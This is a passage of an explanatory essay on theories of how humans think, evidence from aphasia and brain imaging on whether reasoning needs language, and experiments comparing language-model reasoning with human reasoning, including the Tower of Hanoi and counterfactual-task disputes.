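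McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of LoTs*, point out that the six properties could be what a language of thought consists of, or only signs of one. A neural network with all six would have a language of thought in the first case, but in the second it might have the properties for some other reason, without having a language of thought.

### What neural networks have changed

In 2011, Tenenbaum and colleagues wrote of a "strong consensus" that thought needs symbols and structures (quoted in Futrell and Mahowald, 2025, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*). Language models have since weakened the case for that view. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks* (2025) describes how modern networks show abilities that researchers used to treat as evidence of symbols in the human mind, such as combining familiar elements in new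 ways. For example, an image generator can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square.

When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to tell whether a combination of words is new to it. Researchers therefore train transformers on artificial languages and keep some combinations out of the training data for testing. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but failed almost completely when they needed a new structure, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Later researchers attributed some of the failures to quirks of the test, and transformers did much better without those quirks.

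In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, making it work out each one's rules from a few examples. It then followed new instructions as accurately as people did and made some of the same mistakes. This is the best evidence that a network without built-in symbols can be as systematic as a person. But critics found that it failed when an instruction called for more repetitions than it had seen in training. People sometimes fail in this way too, but someone who understands "jump three times" will usually understand "jump nine times".

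Another objection is that networks learn too much. *LLMs and Human Cognition*, a blog post, notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's generation argued that networks could not learn language, while Noam Chomsky now argues that we can learn nothing about language from language models because they would learn impossible languages just as well. Futrell and Mahowald compare a related objection to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles he used to predict the planets' movements around the Earth. With enough circles he could have matched any path, so a good match was little evidence of how planets move.

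The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't justify ignoring networks altogether. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about what networks without symbols could explain, and a network that behaves systematically bears on that claim even if it works nothing like a brain. Futrell and Mahowald themselves think language models teach linguists a lot, although they say the models are not a complete theory of language and that "no one has such a theory".

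### Thinking as weighing probabilities

Probabilistic theories treat thinking as working out how likely various possibilities are, given the evidence. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

In a version of a task that Tenenbaum devised, a machine accepts certain numbers from 1 to 100, and a woman has to work out which. She considers two hypotheses, that it accepts the 50 even numbers or that it accepts the six powers of two from 2 to 64. At first she thinks even numbers are 100 times as likely. Then she learns that the machine accepted 16. If it picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts, 16 had a 1 in 50 chance under the first hypothesis and a 1 in 6 chance under the second, so the evidence favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8.3. Even numbers are still 12 times as likely. If the machine then accepts 8, 2 and 64,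 the four examples together favour powers of two by 8.3⁴, or about 4,800, making them 48 times as likely as even numbers. People draw much the same conclusion from a few examples.

The best evidence for these theories is how well people use what they know about the world. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict things such as how long a man of a certain age would live, or how much a film would earn in total given its earnings so far. Lifespans and film earnings follow very different distributions, and people's typical guesses were close to the best available predictions for each.

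But people also make elementary mistakes with probabilities. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to participants a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had been concerned with social justice as a student. When asked which was more likely, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People also probably don't weigh every hypothesis, since even a simple problem can have millions.

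Resource-limited versions are meant to explain both successes and mistakes. They assume that people make good use of limited time and memory, for example by imagining a few possibilities and going with the majority. Suppose that one of two answers has a 70% chance of being right. Someone who always chose it would be right 70% of the time. Someone who imagined just one possibility, drawn in proportion to the probabilities, would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Imagining three possibilities and taking the majority would raise this only to 61%. If imagining each possibility takes effort, stopping after one may be sensible. But a theorist who is free to choose how much time, memory and effort thinking requires can make almost any mistake look sensible. The explanation is more convincing when researchers measure these requirements separately.

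Probabilistic theories mostly concern what the mind computes, which is Marr's computational level, so they are compatible with several procedures for computing it. The best model of how people learn "wudsy" combines a probabilistic theory with the language of thought by assigning probabilities to hypotheses built from logical parts.

### Fast and slow thinking

Two-system theories divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful one. Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink. Reading is so well practised that "red" comes to mind first, and people have to override it. Many errors in reasoning seem to work the same way. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the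 ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Quick habits clearly differ from careful effort, but it is doubtful that they come from two systems, one quick and error-prone and the other slow and logical. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer problems like the bat and ball within a few seconds while also remembering a pattern of dots. Many of those who got the right answer when they had time to think had already given it under pressure.

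*Beyond the Surface* reports that people chose between gambles more accurately when they answered in under 5 seconds than when they took more than 10. This is weak evidence, since it comes from eight people and was significant only on a one-sided test. People also take longer over choices they find hard, which may be why the slow answers were worse.

Sutton also reports Sripada's finding that language models have a similar split between automatic responses and deeper use of the prompt. This surprised Sripada, who had assumed evolution had built the split into people. If he is right about models, prediction alone can produce a similar split, though the one in people may still have arisen another way.

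### Thinking with the body

According to embodied accounts, thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio studied players of Tetris, a video game in which falling blocks have to fit together. Giving a block a quarter turn on the screen took about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn took about a second. Players often turned blocks on the screen to find out where they would fit, instead of working it out in their heads.

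On stronger versions of this view, even understanding a sentence involves the body. In one experiment, people who read a sentence about moving something away from them seemed to respond faster if their response was also a movement away. But in 2022 a group of 18 laboratories repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. People with almost complete paralysis can still reason well, so the body may be needed at most for learning to think, as with the kittens that walked and the kittens that rode.

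Enactive accounts are more radical. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, described cognition as something a living creature does as it acts in its surroundings, rather than the processing of inner representations. On this view, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is already making sense of its world, because sugar matters to its survival. The approach works well for behaviour guided by what is present. Its main difficulty is explaining, without representations, thoughts about absent things such as next year's budget or the largest prime number below a million.

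### What each account implies for language models

| Account | A model trained on text |
|---|---|
| Language of thought | Thinks if its internal states have reusable parts that it combines by rule. Sentence-like output is not enough. |
| Distributed neural networks | May think, since being a network is no obstacle. It depends on what the network has learned. |
| Probabilistic | Reasons to the extent that its conclusions respond to evidence as they should, by whatever procedure. |
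| Resource-limited probabilistic | The same, but its shortcuts should suit its own limits, which differ from a person's. |
| Two-system | May have fast thinking, and slow thinking too if it can override its habitual answers. |
| Embodied | Lacks some of what people use to think, especially about movement and physical things. |
| Enactive | Does not think, because it is not a living thing that has to keep itself going. |

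Only the enactive account rules out thought in such a model from the start. On most of the others, whether the model thinks depends on facts about it that experiments could reveal. So the question about models isn't completely open, even though these theories conflict about people.

### Two procedures that fit the same choices

Disputes about procedure last so long partly because the evidence fits more than one theory, a problem called underdetermination. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) provide a clear case in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*. They asked 54 people to choose quickly between pairs of job candidates. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 9 on three to five qualities, such as intelligence, and some qualities counted more than others. With three qualities, the weights were 3, 2 and 1.

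A person choosing between two candidates could compute a weighted average of each candidate's ratings and choose the one with the higher average. Or she could pick one of three qualities at random, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and choose whoever is rated higher on it. The second procedure never combines ratings, but over many choices the first quality would still influence her three times as often as the third. Atun and colleagues simulated both procedures and could not tell them apart by analyzing how much each quality influenced the choices.

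The simpler procedure did make more mistakes, choosing the better candidate only 73% of the time with three qualities. So Atun and colleagues changed it so that it moved on to another quality if the candidates were too close on the one it had picked. Its accuracy rose to 83%, about the same as people's.

Response times can separate the two. Consider these two pairs:

| | Weight | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B |
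|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Quality 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Quality 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

In both pairs, A's average is a third of a point higher, so someone who averages should take equally long on each. Someone who looks at one quality should be faster on the first pair, where the candidates differ by at least four points on every quality, than on the second, where they never differ by more than two.

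Atun and colleagues looked at the people whose choices and accuracy fitted both procedures. Larger differences on single qualities did not make these people faster (correlations between −0.02 and 0.05), which favours averaging. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* likewise uses response times as a separate check on strategies inferred from choices.

Even so, the result is not a general theory of how people choose. With three qualities, 17 of the 54 people seemed to rely mainly on the most important one. An earlier experiment by Bergert and Nosofsky, in which people had to learn how useful each clue was, favoured a random one-clue procedure. *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (Lee and Cummins, 2004) suggests that using one clue and using them all may be the same process with different stopping points.

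"Averaging" also doesn't fully specify how people reach a choice. They took about a second and a half to choose, too little time for most of them to have done the multiplication deliberately. A network that weighs everything at once could produce the same result, but perhaps some other process could too.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The claim that nobody knows how humans think conflates three kinds of ignorance. One is a lack of data. Researchers can record single neurons in living people only in rare cases, usually during epilepsy treatment, and even then they can record only a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Better instruments and larger studies should reduce this kind of ignorance, though perhaps slowly.

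Sometimes rival theories fit the same data, even when there is plenty of it. A new kind of measurement can help if the theories predict different results for it. A few thousand response times separated averaging from the one-quality procedure, which a million more choices between job candidates might not have done. But this only works when theories make definite predictions, and several of the accounts above can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

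People also disagree about what a theory of thinking should explain, and more data may not help with that. Millière and Buckner make this point about Lake and Baroni's transformer. Its failures count against it if a theory should explain the perfect systematicity of an ideal reasoner, but some may count in its favour if the theory should explain what people actually do, which is often unsystematic. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), another commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, treats the hypothesis as a source of models that are "always wrong, sometimes useful". People who want a useful description of reasoning can accept that, but not those who want to know what the brain literally does.

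This last disagreement would remain even if researchers understood every step a language model takes. An enactivist and a defender of the language of thought could agree on all those steps and still disagree about whether the model was thinking.

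## Whether human thinking takes place in language

Many people feel that they think in words. Socrates described thinking as the soul talking to itself, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell said on WBUR's *Brainwaves* that many people once believed language and thought were the same thing. If people do think in words, a written argument is close to a transcript of someone's thinking, and a language model trained on such text has learned from the thinking itself. But if people mostly think in some other form, the text records the results of their thinking but not the process. This would also be true if people think in a "language of thought", which isn't English or any other spoken language.

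### Reasoning after severe language loss

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. If people need language to reason, those with severe aphasia should reason badly. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men who had lost almost all use of grammar. When the men matched sentences like "the man killed the lion" to one of two pictures, they did no better than guessing. But they could still do arithmetic in which order and grouping matter just as much.

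| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written sentences matched to pictures (out of 100, guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The three men made 52 mistakes on the bracket problems, but only 7 came from ignoring the brackets. Two of them also had trouble with number words, though all three understood digits perfectly, so they probably weren't doing the sums silently in English.

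Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, gave two people with severe aphasia a logic test. The participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1, and had to work out the rule. One solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people. Both also scored around two standard deviations above the average for their age on shape-pattern puzzles.

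Some people with severe aphasia can also work out what others believe. In one standard test, a familiar container turns out to hold something unexpected, and the participant has to show what someone who hasn't looked inside would expect to find. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) mentions two case studies, each of a person with severe aphasia who passed tests of understanding other people's beliefs or perspectives. One of the two people passed after training.

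This evidence comes from very few people. Judging by his initials, age and illness, the S.A. who solved the bracket problems also took part in the logic study some twenty years later. The three men in the arithmetic study still understood many single words, and they had learned arithmetic before they lost their language. These patients aren't typical either. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes 17 people with global aphasia, the most severe kind, whose other abilities ranged from almost intact to severely impaired. But if even one adult, such as S.A., can solve these problems without grammar, then grammar isn't necessary for solving them, however many other patients fail.

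### What brain scans show

Researchers use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to find a person's language network. This is a set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Researchers then measure the same areas while the person does something else. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson review many such studies in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). They report that the language network is largely inactive when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what others believe. Other areas respond instead, including the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks.

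Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults, 29 according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, with about 20 doing each task. In one task, people judged short written arguments based on the rule that if a block is large, it isn't yellow. In an easy argument, they read that the block was large and judged whether it followed that it wasn't yellow. In a harder one, they read that it was yellow and judged whether it followed that it wasn't large. People were slower and less accurate on the harder arguments, but their language networks were no more active. Activity in the network was slightly higher when people worked out a rule for number lists than when they just applied one, but the difference in activity between sentences and made-up words was more than four times as large.

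Comparing easy and hard arguments would not reveal the language network's contribution if it helped equally in reaching both kinds of conclusion. Both are written in sentences, so the network responds strongly to both, and subtracting one response from the other removes whatever they share. The scans can also miss brief activity, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge. The patients are therefore important evidence, because they solved logic problems with most of the network destroyed.

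At least one task without words engages the language network. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, showed 21 adults drawings of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a police officer. The network responded more when people judged whether the event was plausible than when they judged which way the drawing was moving. Fedorenko and colleagues list judgements about events among the tasks that leave the network largely inactive, which seems too strong given this result.

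However, two men with global aphasia judged the same drawings correctly 91% and 85% of the time, compared with 96% for healthy people of their age. The two men scored only 61% and 46% when matching the drawings to sentences. A brain scan shows that an area is active during a task, but not that the person would fail without it. Perhaps healthy people silently describe a picture to themselves without needing the description to understand it.

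### Evidence that language helps

Larger studies of stroke patients seem to show that language matters for reasoning. Baldo and colleagues gave 81 patients a card-sorting task in which they had to work out a changing rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect". Patients with aphasia completed 2.6 of 6 sorts on average, compared with 4.4 for those without it. Patients who understood speech better also tended to do better on the task (a correlation of 0.46).

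In another group of 60 patients, those with aphasia scored 35% at putting the pictures of a story in order, while the others scored 61%. The patients with aphasia also scored lower at spotting what was missing from a picture, 49% compared with 69%, but this difference was not significant after adjusting for factors such as age and the size of the damaged area. Baldo and colleagues take the contrast between the two tasks as a sign that losing language affects reasoning in particular. But the gaps in scores are similar, at 26 and 20 points.

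Kean and colleagues have a simpler explanation for such correlations. A stroke damages the tissue supplied by the affected blood vessel, and language areas lie close to reasoning areas, so one stroke can damage both. In the group of 60, the damaged area was about four times as large in people with aphasia as in those without. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damaged area, but not for its exact location.

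In verbal interference experiments, healthy people do a task while their speech is occupied with something else. In 1999, Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, then disoriented people by turning them around. To find the object, people had to combine the room's shape with the wall's colour, as in "left of the blue wall". They did this easily while clapping a rhythm, but while repeating recorded speech they often went to the opposite corner, which looks the same if colour is ignored.

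This result has not held up well. In 2008, Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that people given clearer instructions could combine shape and colour while repeating speech. Baldo and colleagues report that five people with aphasia could do a task of this kind, though the researchers who tested them thought language probably assists it. Kean and colleagues add that many interference tasks, such as repeating syllables, occupy the brain areas for producing speech sounds and not the language network, so they provide little evidence about whether people think with words and grammar.

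Number words are a clearer case of language helping people think. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues found that Pirahã adults could lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread in front of them, but made mistakes when they had to remember the spools. They could understand that two groups matched exactly without a word for the number, but a word like "seven" makes the number much easier to remember. This fits the proposal in *Words, grammar, and number concepts* (Varley and Siegal, 2002) that the cognitive power of language comes from its words and not its grammar.

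Language may matter more for learning to reason than for reasoning afterwards. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no access to language until she was 32. On a test of pattern problems, she solved all of those that required only visual matching but only 20% of those that required reasoning about relations. She had also missed all formal schooling, so it is hard to say how much of this difference was due to her lack of language. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that other people who grew up with little or no language have learned mathematics and can reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

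Most of these experiments use short problems. Tenenbaum, one of the researchers behind the 2026 logic study, also calls language a medium of thought for long-term planning, and scanning people while they judge syllogisms can't test that claim. A woman planning a wedding may need lists and conversations, even if she doesn't need words for each inference.

### How much people talk to themselves

Watumull argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them, mainly for communicating with oneself. If he means inner speech, or talking silently in one's head, we can ask how often people do it.

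The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random times. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep and later go over it with an interviewer. In a 2008 study he ran with Christopher Heavey, 30 students reported inner speech in 26% of sampled moments on average, with individual students ranging from 0% to 75%. In about 22% of moments, students reported a definite thought with no words or images, such as wondering whether they had left the oven on. Each student gave only ten samples, so the individual figures are rough, and all the figures depend on students describing their experience accurately.

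In 2024 Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little were worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed, tasks in which the sounds of words matter. They were no worse at switching between tasks, though some psychologists had thought people do this by silently reminding themselves what to do. Some of Hurlburt's students reported hardly any inner speech during his study, which also suggests that not all thinking takes place in inner speech.

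Watumull could say that people think in language unconsciously. That would fit the sampling studies, but it would make the language network's low activity harder to explain. Words are also more ambiguous than thoughts. A man who says "I'll meet you at the bank" knows whether he means the river or the building, so his thought contains something his words don't. The words may still play a part in his thinking, but they can't be all of it.

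### Formal and functional competence

If people can reason without much language, they may also be able to use language well without reasoning well. Fedorenko and colleagues report that some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but appear to have full command of language. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this distinction to models in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), which separates formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as choosing "the keys are lost" over "the keys is lost". Functional competence is using language in the world, which also takes logic, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A person who writes "The keys are in my pocket, so I must have left them at home" shows formal competence but little functional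 competence.

"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" concluded in 2024 that models had become very good at formal competence in English but were still patchy at functional competence. It predicted that they would need specialised parts for functional competence, which developers could build in or which might emerge during training.

Fedorenko and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, have since written about newer models. In the 2026 logic study, they and their colleagues say that language models have had impressive successes on some reasoning tests, but they cite many findings that this reasoning is not robust. They add that models do much better on formal problems when they translate the sentences into logical notation and pass them to a separate theorem-proving program.

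In his own 2026 essay, Tenenbaum is more critical and says that language models fall far short on functional competence. He reports that GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME in December 2025 but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. These scores support his description of models' abilities as "jagged" better than his claim that they fall far short, because solving AIME problems requires functional competence. OpenAI has since released newer models, and a low score doesn't show whether a model reasoned badly or misread the questions.

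### Whether a language model is only a language network

According to MIT's *Separating logic and language*, language models are trained entirely on text yet convincingly simulate some kinds of human reasoning. Some people might still conclude from the brain evidence that the models can't reason. They could argue that the brain's language network doesn't do logic and that a language model is an artificial version of that network. Tenenbaum reports some evidence that the two are similar, since even a small model like GPT-2 can predict how the human language network responds to sentences. In the MIT piece, Kean suggests that comparing models with the brain might help in designing future models.

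Language models resemble the human language network in how they process sentences, but this doesn't show that they do nothing else. The name "language model" describes what a model learns to predict, which includes mathematics and computer code. People process these largely outside their language networks, so a model that predicts them well has to match the results of several human brain systems, even if it contains nothing like those systems. The human language and multiple demand networks do different jobs, but both are made of neurons. One transformer might also do both jobs, in separate parts or in the same ones. The brain evidence is a good reason not to treat fluent writing as proof of reasoning, but it doesn't show that a fluent system can't reason.

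### Whether a model trained on text has to compute in words

A model that learned everything from text need not work in words throughout. Its input and output are tokens, but the layers in between compute with vectors, and nothing about the training requires each vector to stand for a word. Kean and colleagues make a similar point about people. They argue that when language helps someone learn an idea, this no more shows that she thinks in language than learning from pictures shows that she thinks with her visual system.

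However, a reasoning model writes its trace in words, and a long calculation may depend on them. The men with aphasia in the arithmetic study could also write down intermediate results, but they used digits. So a model may rely more on words to solve a long problem than S.A. did to solve a bracket problem, even though the text it learned from mostly records the results of human thinking.

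## How model reasoning compares with human reasoning in experiments

If researchers had given the men with severe aphasia only written logic problems, the men would have failed because they couldn't understand the questions, and they would have seemed unable to reason. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure.

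Tests can overstate or understate what language models can do. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can do well for the wrong reasons, either because its training text contained the test questions or because the test has a giveaway. If every invalid argument in a test happened to contain the word "some", a model could get full marks by looking for that word. A model can also have an ability and still fail because something unrelated gets in the way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that inferring an underlying capacity from performance requires a separate argument for each capacity. For example, a high score in mathematics is little evidence that a model can work out what someone believes.

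### What a fair comparison requires

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that many comparisons between people and machines are unfair because the two face different tasks. For instance, some image-recognition networks label a picture that looks like television static as an armadillo. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person is free to say that the picture shows nothing, so the label alone doesn't show that the network sees very differently from people. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures like these and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. They guessed right far more often than chance, so part of the difference between people's answers and the networks' came from the instructions.

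Practice also affects how models compare with people. In one comparison, people did better than language models at long nested sentences such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", but only the people had received instructions and practice with feedback. When Andrew Lampinen later gave large models a short prompt with a few example sentences, the models did as well as the people or better.

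Memory aids are easy to overlook. A reasoning model that writes a trace has something like scratch paper, which gives it an advantage over people who do sums in their heads. People who have paper get a similar advantage over a model that must answer at once.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe a human-centred bias in how researchers read the results. When a person who can add makes a mistake, people call it a slip, but they often take a model's mistake as proof that it can't add. Some also deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. Millière and Rathkopf object to this too, and they seem right if the question is whether the model can add, since a strange method that works for any two numbers is still a way of adding. But whether the model adds as people do depends on its method.

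### Telling reasoning from recall

One way to detect memorised answers is to compare an old test with a new one. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models did worse on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one. People did better on the 2025 problems, which suggests that they were not harder. The models may have seen the 2024 problems in training. But each year has only 30 problems, so the difference might be partly luck.

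Psychologists had the same difficulty testing whether models can track what other people believe. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests, which ask where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. Those tests had been in print for decades. When other researchers wrote new ones from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. In another study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new problems, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

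New wording may not be enough if a model has learned the general pattern of a test. Researchers therefore use counterfactual tasks, which keep the form of a familiar problem but change an assumption, so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Take the sum 47 + 38, but in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 8 is fifteen, which is one nine and six left over. Write 6 and carry 1.
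2. In the next column, 4 + 3 + 1 is eight. Write 8.
3. The answer is 86.

A model that had only memorised ordinary sums would answer 85. A model that had learned how carrying works could adapt the procedure.

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models tasks like this, including arithmetic in other bases and chess with the starting squares of some pieces swapped. GPT-4 did much worse on the changed versions than on the ordinary ones, but still clearly better than guessing. One would expect this from a model that relied partly on familiar cases and partly on procedures that transfer. People would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least until they had practised.

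Something other than a lack of reasoning can cause a model to fail a counterfactual task. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested analogies such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?", using an alphabet in a scrambled order. People did well, but GPT models made many more mistakes than with the normal alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and that GPT-4 was bad at this kind of counting. When they let it write and run a short program to count, it solved the analogies about as well as people.

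Researchers had a similar argument about false beliefs. In one test, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still often answered as if the label would fool her. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues later spelled out what follows from a bag being transparent, which removed many of the errors. Pi and colleagues concluded that the errors came from too little knowledge about transparent bags, not from a failure to represent beliefs. That may be right, but telling a model that the woman can see the popcorn also leaves it much less to infer.

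Familiarity still seemed to matter for the reasoning models of 2025. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, had DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models add long numbers, and all three did worse in binary than in decimal. Binary addition has simpler rules, since each column contains only zeros and ones. But both people and models can easily lose track in a long row of zeros and ones, so lack of familiarity may not be the whole explanation.

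### Why models fail at longer puzzles

The best-known dispute about performance and competence concerns puzzles that researchers can make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player first moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

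M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks need 7 moves and ten disks need 1,023. Each extra disk doubles the work, although the method stays the same.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They ran 25 attempts at each size and had a program check every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Near that point they started writing shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their length limit.

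Two further results seemed especially damaging. When Shojaee and colleagues included a complete method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the model still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In the river puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the internet contains fewer worked examples of the larger river puzzles. If so, the models depended on having seen similar solutions.

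Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most serious objection was that some of the river puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat, yet the models had scored zero for failing to get them across. He also argued that long answers run into limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens, but a thirteen-disk solution takes 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the fifteen-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

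Lawsen was right that some of the river puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with six or more pairs. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. But output limits don't explain the collapse at eight disks, where a full solution takes about 2,600 tokens and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have. That might explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start.

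The programs are also weaker evidence than they look, partly because Lawsen ran only a few trials. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the models had probably seen the program many times. Writing it shows that a model can produce the general method, but the model may have remembered the method rather than worked it out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with ten attempts at each puzzle size. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached, so no single answer was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often got stuck in loops.

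On solvable river puzzles, the same model did far better than the earlier results suggested. With four seats in the boat, it got 100 pairs across in nearly 200 moves. This task is long but easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of moves work, so length alone did not make a puzzle hard for it.

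Raju and Netrapalli offer a different explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results. They gave three models a ten-disk puzzle and asked for the first c moves. They numbered the disks in a random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. They also supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the first 1 from the right is in third place, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell steeply as c increased.

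They propose that attention is slightly inaccurate and that the inaccuracies add up over a long text until they tip the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, one for how noisy the model is (r) and one for how many kinds of mistake are plausible. When the second number is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

With an invented noise level of r = 0.0001, it gives:

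| Moves requested | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

The model in this example works the same way at 400 moves as at 50, but on a graph its accuracy would look like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it usually fitted well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula did fit once they made the model follow a single method.

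Other processes could produce a similar curve, so a good fit doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause. But it undermines a common way of interpreting these experiments. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They assumed that a model that reasons would get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns would fail abruptly. They found abrupt falls, often of more than 50 percentage points, and concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb.

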